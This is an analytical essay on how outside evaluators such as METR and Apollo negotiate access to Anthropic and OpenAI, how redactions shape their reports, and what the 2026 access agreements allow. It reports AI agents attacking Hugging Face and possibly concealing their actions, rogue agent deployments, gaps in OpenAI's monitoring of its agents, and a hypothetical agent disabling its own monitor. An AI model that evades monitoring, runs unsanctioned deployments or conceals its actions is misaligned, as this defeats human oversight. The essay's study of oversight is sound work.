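Ojewale and colleagues began with people in their own professional networks who had done notable audits, then followed recommendations. This is a sensible way to find experienced auditors, but it misses anyone who never got access, abandoned an audit after a legal threat or left the field. Surveys of AI companies may also miss former employees who agreed not to criticise their employer. Until 2024, OpenAI required departing staff to sign such an agreement to keep their vested shares.

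People with something to hide are also less likely to answer. Suppose 40 of 100 evaluators have withheld a serious finding, and a quarter of them answer a survey, compared with three-quarters of the others. The survey gets 55 replies, ten of them from people who withheld something. Even if everyone answers truthfully, the measured rate is 18%, while the true rate is 40%.

Anonymity protects respondents less in a small field, where their speciality and the model they tested may be enough to identify them. Anonymity also makes it harder to check that respondents are genuine. AIWI monitors how people move through its survey and includes questions that only staff at these companies could answer. These precautions are reasonable, but they may deter employees who already fear exposure.

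Survey researchers can protect people who answer sensitive questions by having each respondent privately toss a coin, say "yes" if it lands heads, and answer truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can tell what any single "yes" means, but about half of all respondents say it because of the coin, so the researcher can estimate the true share from the total. The coin tosses make the estimate less precise. If 40 of 100 evaluators had withheld a finding and all 100 took part, the estimate could easily fall anywhere between about 22% and 58%.

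## What evaluators published about AI companies, and what was left out

Surveys rely on people to admit that they held something back. Published evaluations can give firmer evidence because readers can compare them with the terms under which the evaluator worked. Most of the evaluations below are METR's, since METR has tested leading developers' models for years and often describes its terms in detail. In every case, the developer gave the evaluator access voluntarily.

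### The first tests of GPT-4

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave several versions of the model to the evaluation team of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. That team became METR later the same year. The team could not fine-tune the model (train it further for particular tasks), and it never had the version that OpenAI released. OpenAI acknowledged that the team would need both to reliably judge the model's risky abilities.

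A confidentiality agreement covered METR's work on GPT-4. METR later explained that it had neither a right nor a duty to tell outsiders what it found, and that nobody formally expected its results to influence the release. It asked people not to think of it as having "audited" GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude, which it had also tested, and said it had not provided meaningful oversight of either. METR made this statement because people were unsure whether it was an auditor. The confusion is understandable, since anyone who hears only that outsiders tested a model before its release could mistake research for oversight.

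METR still describes its own role modestly. On a page headed by its newer proposal, *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR says it evaluates models partly to try out arrangements for outside evaluators.

Readers could learn a little more about what was left out of METR's August 2025 evaluation of GPT-5. OpenAI reviewed the report before publication, and Lucas Sato of METR listed the redactions in an online discussion: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had sent to OpenAI. Sato said that none of them had affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that the company's review was reasonable for a report that METR had not meant as formal oversight. The list is reassuring, but few readers would have found it, because it appeared in a reply to a comment.

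### Reviews of Anthropic's own risk reports

In some evaluations, the developer writes the risk report and an outsider reviews it. In October 2025, METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. METR read redacted and unredacted drafts, and obtained further nonpublic evidence in writing and in conversation. Both Anthropic's report and METR's review were revised several times as a result. Such revisions usually improve a report, but they can also remove the record of what was wrong with the first draft.

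METR worked around this problem in its later reviews. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, it published one review of the version dated 11 February and another dated 3 March, with an appendix on the differences between them. METR had seen five passages that Anthropic removed from the public report, and its review commented on the redactions. METR had also seen a draft of an internal Anthropic review, and Anthropic had answered more than two dozen of its questions.

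The harshest of these reviews was METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026. It concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development (R&D). Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too coarse, and it had counted one missing answer as a "no". On the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's claim. METR agreed only because of other evidence, including its own tests, that had appeared since the model's release.

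METR again published two versions, one on the report as Anthropic first wrote it and one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections. It recommended the first to readers. An evaluator can therefore get a mistake fixed privately and still tell the public that the company made it. This resembles the arrangement suggested earlier for evaluators who rely on private influence.

This review is good evidence that METR is willing to embarrass a company whose cooperation it needs. Anthropic did not cut off METR's access afterwards, and about three months later it began giving METR much more sensitive data. In the access model, *p* seems to have been low for this kind of criticism. But METR had accepted Anthropic's conclusion and criticised how well Anthropic argued for it. Anthropic might have reacted differently if METR had found that the model was too dangerous to use.

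### The Frontier Risk Report

METR announced a plan in its *November 2025 progress report* to assess each AI company as a whole, instead of one model at a time, and to combine the results into regular reports on the industry. It tried this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026, and published the Frontier Risk Report in May. The report was about "rogue deployments", groups of AI agents running without human knowledge or permission.

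METR could read the unedited chains of thought of the internal models it tested, and it wrote each company a private report on its findings. METR also wrote the public report, but the companies decided which of their nonpublic information it could disclose. A week before the planned publication date, METR sent the companies a draft as a courtesy and made minor changes in response to their comments.

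In its announcement, reposted in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote that companies could approve nonpublic evidence "but had no editorial control". For example, a company could stop METR from publishing how much of its agents' activity the company monitored, but could not make METR call the monitoring adequate. This was an improvement on earlier arrangements, under which METR had to submit some of its evaluation reports for approval. However, by withholding evidence, a company could still affect how convincing METR's conclusions looked.

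Companies could also leave without anyone outside knowing. METR let each company "exit silently", for any reason, any time before that company approved any nonpublic information for the report. METR wrote the private reports before the companies approved anything, so a company could read METR's findings and then decide whether to stay.

If six companies joined an exercise like this and two left after receiving alarming private reports, the public report would cover only the other four. It would contain nothing alarming, yet could be entirely accurate. Nothing suggests that this happened in METR's pilot, but under such terms a reader who sees four companies named can't infer that only four took part.

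The option to withdraw probably also gave companies an advantage in disagreements about redactions. A company could withdraw while it was still deciding what METR could publish, so METR risked losing all of that company's evidence if it insisted on publishing one piece. But the process was new to everyone, and some companies might have refused to start if leaving early would look like an admission that METR had found something.

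### METR's account of its own restraint

METR said it had not designed the pilot to provide "robust accountability". Companies could redact or anonymise any nonpublic information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. The companies removed several details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not mark where. At the start of the report, METR states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing else that was important to its conclusions. METR acknowledged that this judgement was subjective.

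METR also said that its work depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that this had affected its decisions. It had offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and had set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It had also sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its main question.

METR's account is much better evidence than Bauer-Kahan's second-hand account of evaluators who wanted companies to give them access again, because METR was describing its own decisions and had little reason to exaggerate how far it had accommodated the companies. METR's account shows that the need for good relations with companies affected at least one published evaluation.

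METR's account shows less about how large the effect was. METR says the claims it left out were both weak and marginal, so it could have kept a weak claim that mattered to the main question, or a solid one that didn't. A reader who commented under METR's summary dropped these conditions and wrote that METR had refrained from unflattering claims to preserve relationships. The same reader made a better point about bargaining power: "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

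Leaving out weak and irrelevant claims is normal editing if an author does it to praise and criticism alike. If METR did it only to criticism, the report would slightly favor the companies, even though each cut was defensible. METR could settle whether it treated both alike by having someone outside the project compare the drafts with the final text.

METR stood by its conclusions despite all this. It is probably right that no redaction reversed them, since it had seen the redacted material. It is less able to judge its own tone. The agents in Moore and colleagues' experiments also knew that their role had influenced them, but they badly underestimated how much.

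### Six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

On 29 July 2026, about two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended, OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation of it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published the results as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its report. They had not seen OpenAI's report in advance, and checking its claims was not part of their job.

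Descriptions of the team and its time on site can seem inconsistent. METR's version of the report by Wijk and colleagues lists two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee working for METR under contract, while Redwood's copy introduces the same third investigator as Redwood's chief scientist. OpenAI and the team had planned a single two-day visit, but OpenAI then invited the team back for two days on 5 August and two more on 15 August, for a total of six days. That count starts on the morning of 30 July, although the team began work the evening before.

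The investigation covered seven questions, including what the agents had done, how they had reasoned, and whether they had tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behavior. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and how well the company had investigated and responded. It also excluded how the behavior had arisen in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern.

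A day before the agreement, METR had published a list of what such investigations need. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it included running every model involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff, and searching the training data for similar incidents. The team interviewed nine researchers and eventually got nearly complete transcripts. It could not run the main model, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers, and the investigation's scope excluded the role of training.

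The team's transcripts were incomplete at first. In its first draft, the team wrote that it could not reach confident conclusions, partly because it did not know how OpenAI had selected the data. OpenAI invited it back. In the second draft, the team warned that its roughly 285 transcripts probably covered only a minority of the agents' activity in the attack. OpenAI repeated the analysis with a larger sample, estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the activity, and invited the team back to study a much fuller set. This final set of about 1,300 transcripts came from agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

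An evaluator that is free to describe the limits of its evidence therefore seems to have some bargaining power, because a company that wants to be believed has a reason to supply missing data before the evaluator reports the gap. OpenAI may also have wanted an accurate report for its own sake, and it was still collecting data for its own investigation.

OpenAI had agreed from the start that the team could describe the scope and terms in general, but OpenAI could redact anything else that was nonpublic. The team's private report contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property, and the team paraphrased others. The team also edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. Someone who reads only the final text can't tell whether the edits to tone made the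 report fairer or just milder.

As in the Frontier Risk Report, the team disclosed that METR's relationships with companies had affected its decisions. It said it was also worried that its report might discourage AI developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents in future, and that this influenced how it drafted and edited the report and which redactions it agreed to. It stood by its substantive conclusions.

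This worry concerns everyone's access, not just METR's. In the access model, even an evaluator with no interest in its own future would hesitate to publish a harsh report if it might make other companies refuse access to other investigators. The motive is admirable, but it applies just as strongly to the next incident, and probably more strongly to a worse one, when a company has the most to fear from letting investigators in.

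The team also depended on OpenAI for its tools. It used free credits that it valued at about $400,000, mostly to have OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol analyse transcripts too long for three people to read. Some of the agents in the incident ran on the same model. The team warned that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and said it could not rule out deliberate deception in the analysis.

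Commenters on the forum LessWrong disagreed about *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*. One wrote that it "cannot be called an independent report in any sense", because OpenAI could redact it and could decline to invite the investigators again. This commenter praised the team but blamed OpenAI's terms, and wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents. Another complained that the team was far too small and its scope far too narrow. Others replied that OpenAI had let the team return twice, and that the report was much better than having only the company's account.

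"In any sense" goes too far, since the team drew its own conclusions and forced a correction to its evidence by describing the gaps in it. The complaint about scope is stronger, because the excluded questions were largely about OpenAI's own conduct. A completely candid team could therefore have answered all seven of its questions without saying whether the company had been careless.

One of the investigators wrote more freely in a personal post, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, describing the attack in the subtitle as "a major warning shot" and possibly the last. A note on the post made clear that the views were the investigator's own. The post suggests that OpenAI's terms did not stop the investigators from voicing alarm. Its blunter tone isn't evidence of pressure on the report, because people usually write more bluntly on a blog than in a report with three authors.

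### A 61-page report and a public summary

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI on a pilot test of how well the company monitored its own AI agents. Other METR staff were investigating the Hugging Face attack at the time. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two researchers saw internal code and documents and could talk to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the building.

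OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. The evaluators had agreed in advance to publish only a broad account, and OpenAI could redact sensitive information from it. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions. They said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

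This last restriction matters more than the summary's length. Readers of the Frontier Risk Report knew that companies had cut material, and METR had told them that the cuts were unimportant to its conclusions. Readers of the OpenAI summary have no such assurance, because the evaluators could not have said on their own that anything was missing, even if OpenAI had removed the most serious finding.

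Secrecy is easier to justify here than in most evaluations, because publishing all the gaps in a monitoring system could help someone exploit them. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, which relays a CNBC story, says the evaluators had not intended the pilot to give the public full transparency about the system. The risk of exploitation is a reason to withhold technical details, but the evaluators could have stated that OpenAI had redacted something without helping anyone defeat the monitoring.

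The summary was still unflattering to OpenAI. METR reported several new vulnerabilities and, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*, estimated that only about 75% to 94% of the activity of OpenAI's more powerful internal agents was eligible for monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the vulnerabilities that affected its working safeguards, but METR had not checked the fixes.

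OpenAI's terms have since changed. A November 2026 agreement allows Apollo Research to explain how redactions affect its conclusions, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi.

### The redaction dispute of November 2026

On 5 November 2026, METR published a report on how quickly Anthropic was improving its models and how much of that speed came from using AI to do the research. Anthropic had invited METR's researchers in. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) says they used staff interviews and about 11 weeks of internal data, provided from mid-August to late October.

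Anthropic gave METR exceptionally deep access. Extracts in thezvi list test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, surveys of how much AI helped each team, and about 15 interviews with important staff. METR also met frequently with two Anthropic researchers and believed that nobody at the company knew more about measuring this acceleration. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive. Anthropic also redacted METR's detailed description of the data METR had seen, leaving a summary.

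METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It thought AI was probably responsible for most of the current acceleration. It saw no sign that a shortage of computing power, data or new ideas would significantly slow progress in the next 12 months, but warned that its view on this had changed several times as it learned more.

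METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact anything in it. In return, METR could disclose what kind of access it had, that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR announced that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that "the public must rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal".

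Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, defended the company the same day. He accepted that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that revealing exactly what was driving the acceleration would expose commercially sensitive information and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He also said that METR had been completely free to reach its own conclusions, many of which matched his. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision but said it was still weighing the benefits and drawbacks, and he promised that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks.

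The safety argument is serious. If a technique has doubled the pace of research at one company, publishing it could speed up the others. But Anthropic would also want to hide the same details from rivals for purely commercial reasons, so an outsider can't tell which reason led to a particular redaction. The announcement also came shortly before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public, when it had an obvious interest in protecting its methods.

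Neither reason requires hiding the evidence from everyone outside the company. A second evaluator or a legislative committee could read the full report in confidence and say whether the redactions were justified and whether the evidence supported METR's conclusions. Mowshowitz was glad that Anthropic had allowed the investigation, and he accepted heavy redactions in exchange. He also took up the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company.

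In August, Anthropic had its own model, Mythos 5, review a draft of the company's risk report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft left out or over-redacted anything. The review took 24 minutes and began with a note about the model's conflict of interest. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to keep the company to its public mission, could have asked for an outside review of the report, but according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, it had not.

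METR reviewed parts of the August report and published a second document on 5 November about the section on automated R&D. METR had read the public version, a private version and other nonpublic data, and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in August that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. This figure is not directly comparable with METR's estimate for October, which compared the models' rate of improvement with that of an earlier period. METR's criticism therefore rests on its judgement of all the evidence, much of which the public can't see.

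In May, METR had described a high bar for contesting redactions, but in November it publicly objected to them. The November cuts were much larger, and METR may also have felt more secure after its recent fundraising. The objection seems to have been possible because the agreement expressly allowed METR to mention the redactions. Under the terms of the OpenAI monitoring pilot, METR would have needed OpenAI's consent to publish the same complaint.

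### How much the damaging findings prove

Evaluators who depend on access have published substantial criticism of AI companies. METR found that Anthropic had miscounted its own survey, said publicly that the company had understated how fast its research was accelerating, and helped find weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. The Frontier Risk Report concluded that AI agents inside leading companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, though not ones that would be hard to shut down. After the November report, Ajeya Cotra, a METR employee who had also investigated the Hugging Face attack, wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" set out in its own safety policy.

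Some of these findings were less damaging to the companies than others. The finding about rogue deployments concerned the whole industry, and METR had tried to avoid comparing companies. OpenAI had seen the flaws in its monitoring long before the public did, and could announce that it had fixed the important ones. That is normal practice for security flaws, but it also makes publication much less damaging. A company about to sell shares may not mind the November report's independent estimate that it is improving its products twice as fast as before. That finding alarmed people who worry about AI, but it could also have attracted investors.

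METR and its colleagues were also frank about models, monitoring systems and the quality of written arguments, but published much less about whether executives had made reckless decisions. The Hugging Face agreement ruled out some of the questions that might have led to that subject. Similarly, the employees whom Milliken and colleagues interviewed spoke freely about a project but not about the people in charge. The evaluators' focus may result from the agreements or from their technical expertise as much as from caution.

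The share of findings that METR publishes, *s* in the earlier example, is clearly well above zero, but the public reports alone can't show how far above. OpenAI has the private 61-page report on monitoring, Anthropic has the private 100-page report on acceleration, and METR presumably knows what is in both. Someone with no stake in either company could compare them with the public versions and count the serious findings that were left out.

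## The access agreements of October and November 2026

In each of these cases, how much METR could tell the public depended on terms it had agreed to beforehand, usually in private. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced some of their terms for evaluators, a few weeks after both had made public promises on the subject. The difference between the promises and the terms gives some idea of how much bargaining power evaluators have.

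### Promises in September, bargaining in October

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in a September essay that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them. He said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September that evaluators at his company would have "employee-like access", and OpenAI also said that month that evaluators should have "editorial independence". Access and editorial independence are separate, since a company could grant either without the other.

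In the private negotiations, however, both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because findings might reveal trade secrets, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets* (13 October 2026). The companies also worried that evaluators working in their offices could take what they learned to rivals. The precautions under discussion included having company employees observe the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

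Both precautions would make evaluators somewhat less independent. Employees are less likely to mention a problem while a colleague is watching. An evaluator that can work at only one company has more to lose by publishing, because it can't work elsewhere if that company ends the arrangement. METR has since reached agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so neither can have banned whole organisations from working with the other, though a ban might still apply to individual staff.

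The companies' worry is reasonable, because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For example, a new training method might explain why a model has begun to hide its reasoning and also be the method a rival would most like to copy. Someone with knowledge of the companies' past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

On 14 October, METR proposed in a page called "Our approach to working with AI companies" that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication of assessments, and openness about redactions and limits on access. METR's recent experience helps explain these proposals. During the summer's pilot test of OpenAI's monitoring, OpenAI employees accompanied the evaluators on site, and the evaluators could not disclose redactions on their own. Two months after the test ended, its public summary was still unpublished.

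### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that the company had recently become more open in the negotiations. Public attention may have helped, but the two sides may already have been close to a deal when the first article appeared.

Anthropic is sorting its evaluators into three tiers. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but the evaluators can challenge these in public. Reuters named no evaluator in the second tier. METR is the only evaluator in the third tier, with similar publication rights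 but much more access.

Anthropic gives six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams and encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. That encouragement may matter as much as the access to internal systems, since even bank examiners, who had a legal right to data, needed bankers to explain it.

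Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can say publicly what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether the removal was justified, without revealing the material. Since METR is not supposed to see those three kinds of information, redacting them should rarely remove much.

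METR's report on the pace of Anthropic's research came out three weeks later with far heavier cuts, because Anthropic could redact anything in it. The study used data from mid-August onwards, so METR and Anthropic may have agreed its terms before the October announcement. METR's later reports will better show whether the categories are as narrow as they sound.

The tiers also give evaluators the prospect of more access. Anthropic told Reuters it would consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights after the current review. SecureBio therefore has to judge Anthropic's work while Anthropic is deciding whether to move it up a tier. In the access model, *V* is larger for future rounds than for the present one, so an evaluator risks losing more by being candid. Trying out an evaluator before trusting it with sensitive data is sensible, but Anthropic could reduce this pressure by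 fixing in advance what an evaluator must do to move up.

Anthropic also requires evaluators to be independent, which rules out holding its shares or taking its funding, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. METR meets this requirement if free use of Anthropic's models doesn't count as funding. Anthropic is still working out a partnership with Faculty, which is a harder case because its owner, Accenture, has a business relationship with Anthropic.

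### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with what it called "embedded assessors": Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models. In June, METR (2026) had disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about the model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's terms had already improved since then. Under the new agreements, assessors can publish their findings once OpenAI has redacted confidential information.

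In a post quoted by ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said it would give assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff. But what each assessor gets depends on its task, and most of the tasks are narrow.

Apollo will have six researchers inside OpenAI for four months. They will test four claims:

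- Training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI used them internally.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold or redact information just because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI can still remove confidential evidence behind Apollo's conclusions. Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not assess.

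Apollo's researchers can talk only to employees OpenAI has approved, though they can suggest names. If another employee approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. They can publish information from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it (Apollo calls this an attestation) or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

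METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. METR can set its own priorities within that run, test intermediate versions of the model, and examine records from training and monitoring. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a second study of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not settled its scope.

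OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the first study is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in thezvi that METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. In October, METR had written that researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

Transluce has six weeks to check the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The two organisations plan about eight more weeks of work in early 2027, when Transluce would have broader access and learn how test results influence decisions to release a model. Like SecureBio, Transluce has to deliver its first findings to a company that can still decide how much access to give it next.

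Goodfire will analyse models during training to help find and fix problems. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but its main task is to help OpenAI, so it is less of a watchdog than the others.

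### The terms compared

The table covers five of the arrangements and omits Goodfire's, whose terms Mother Jones found the vaguest of OpenAI's four. A dash means that neither the press coverage nor the announcement extracts it quotes specify the term.

| Term | Anthropic and METR | Anthropic and SecureBio | OpenAI and Apollo | OpenAI and METR | OpenAI and Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the evaluator | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
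| Access | Similar to risk assessment staff | Narrow review of one chapter | Agreed models, data, records and staff | One training run and its records | Selected models, tests, documents and staff |
| Veto over publication | None | Yes, approval needed | None, but staff remarks need attestation or independent proof | Can publish after redaction | Cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Narrow categories | Part of approval | Confidential information, including evidence | Confidential information | Confidential information |
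| Right to describe redactions | Yes, and to dispute them | – | Yes, including their effect on conclusions | – | – |
| Payment | None, but free use of models | – | OpenAI supplies tools and computing power | None, but free use of models | OpenAI supplies tools and computing power |
| Duration | – | – | Four months | – | Six weeks |
| Exit terms | – | – | – | – | – |

METR negotiated with Anthropic and OpenAI in the same autumn, with the same staff, funding and reputation. Anthropic gave it broad access, while OpenAI gave it access to one training run. METR had asked OpenAI for more, so the difference seems to come mainly from what each company was willing to offer. A good reputation helps an evaluator get invited but apparently doesn't let it set the terms of its access.

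Exit terms matter because they affect how much an evaluator risks by publishing. In the access model's first example (*V* = 1, *d* = 0.8, *p* = 0.3), a finding had to be worth more than 1.2. A contract that guarantees the next *k* rounds leaves only the later ones at risk, so the threshold becomes

*p* · *d*<sup>*k*</sup> · *dV*/(1 − *d*).

One guaranteed round lowers it from 1.2 to 0.96, and five lower it to about 0.39. A short pilot therefore protects an evaluator much less than a long contract that the developer can't end early. METR's right to publish without approval would be worth less if Anthropic could send METR's staff home the day after they published.

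### One unfavourable finding under two agreements

Suppose an AI agent inside a company switches off the system that monitors it. Evaluators find this in the company's records. Over lunch, an engineer tells them that managers knew within a day and let similar agents keep running for a month.

At Anthropic, METR could ask other staff about this and look for the managers' decision in the internal systems it can use. It might not find the decision if the only record was in legally privileged documents. If METR did find it, it could report both the incident and the managers' response, since Anthropic can't veto findings on incidents or practices. Anthropic might remove a detail of the model's architecture that helped explain the incident, and METR could publicly question the removal.

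At OpenAI, Apollo could probably report the incident itself. One of its four claims is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and OpenAI has agreed to show flagged behaviour to Apollo. The managers' response would be much harder to report. If OpenAI had not approved the engineer as a contact, Apollo would have to involve the company before continuing, which might well end the conversation.

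Even if the engineer was an approved contact, Apollo would still need OpenAI's attestation or independent proof. It could search the records it had, but it would have no access to Slack, where OpenAI's employees message one another. If OpenAI declined to attest to the engineer's account, the public might learn only that OpenAI had refused to confirm something. Material about managers' judgement is therefore the most likely to be left out, and METR and its colleagues had already published relatively little on that subject.

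The attestation rule has a sensible purpose, because an engineer's lunchtime remark could be wrong. A careful journalist would also want confirmation, but could get it from a second employee. Apollo probably couldn't, because its discussion with the second employee would also need attestation or proof.

An evaluator in Anthropic's first tier would be worse off than Apollo, because Anthropic could refuse to let it publish such a finding even if the finding fell within its narrow task. The two companies' best terms therefore differ less than Anthropic's own top and bottom tiers do, at least on the right to publish.

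### What a notice of redaction tells readers

The right to mention redactions can be very useful even when the evaluator can't restore the missing material. In the earlier example of 1,000 evaluations, evaluators made 160 serious findings and missed another 40 problems. Suppose the evaluators try to publish everything, but companies remove half of the findings and also make harmless cuts to a tenth of the 840 reports that never contained a finding.

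If evaluators can't mention the cuts, a model with an uncritical report has a 13% chance of a problem, the same as when evaluators held back half of their findings themselves. If evaluators can mention the cuts, readers can separate the 756 uncritical reports without a notice of cuts, where the chance of a problem is 4.8%, from the 164 with one, where it is about 51%. A company would have much less to gain by removing a finding, because the notice itself would raise suspicion.

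Redaction notices work only while harmless cuts are fairly uncommon. If a company removes something from every report, every report carries a notice, and readers are back at 13%. AI companies have many ordinary secrets to protect, so evaluators also need to say whether a cut matters. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and METR can say whether it considers Anthropic's redactions justified.

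An evaluator can describe missing evidence only if it knows the evidence exists. OpenAI could therefore hide more through its right to withhold information from Apollo than through its right to redact. Apollo can list the questions it was unable to assess, but it may never ask about an incident that appears in none of the records it sees. Employees could tell Apollo about such an incident, which is one reason restrictions on talking to them matter.

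### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, criticised the limits on access. She said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's Slack messages. She said employees help outside researchers "find your blind spots".

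Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, reported that in many cases OpenAI can also approve each member of an assessor's team. OpenAI may need to check people before giving them access to sensitive systems. But a company with this power could accept an organisation while rejecting the team member most critical of the company, and the public would see only the organisation's name.

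Mowshowitz objected more broadly that none of the four assessors is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This seems more serious than the lack of Slack access, because even if all four write excellent and candid reports, the public may not learn whether OpenAI did what it said it would do.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also said that the company was retreating from Altman's promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called "employee-like access" an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. Mikita Balesni said he had seen auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and scope. He said nobody had a good answer when he asked colleagues why this was necessary if Altman had already promised employee-like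 access.

All three have reason to be angry with OpenAI, but Balesni saw the negotiations he describes from inside the company. His account supports what Reuters reported from unnamed sources a month earlier. It also suggests that a chief executive's public promise gave the evaluators less leverage than it should have.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to "deepen these relationships over time". It said assessors can ask to talk to employees not on the approved list, and can request statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on frontier assurances, said assessors were getting "deep access" to the tools and models most important for checking its main safety claims.

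OpenAI also described the agreements as a first phase and said they supported its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz found the claim about the Accord plausible, but noticed that OpenAI had not mentioned Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. He still welcomed the agreements because OpenAI had made them voluntarily.

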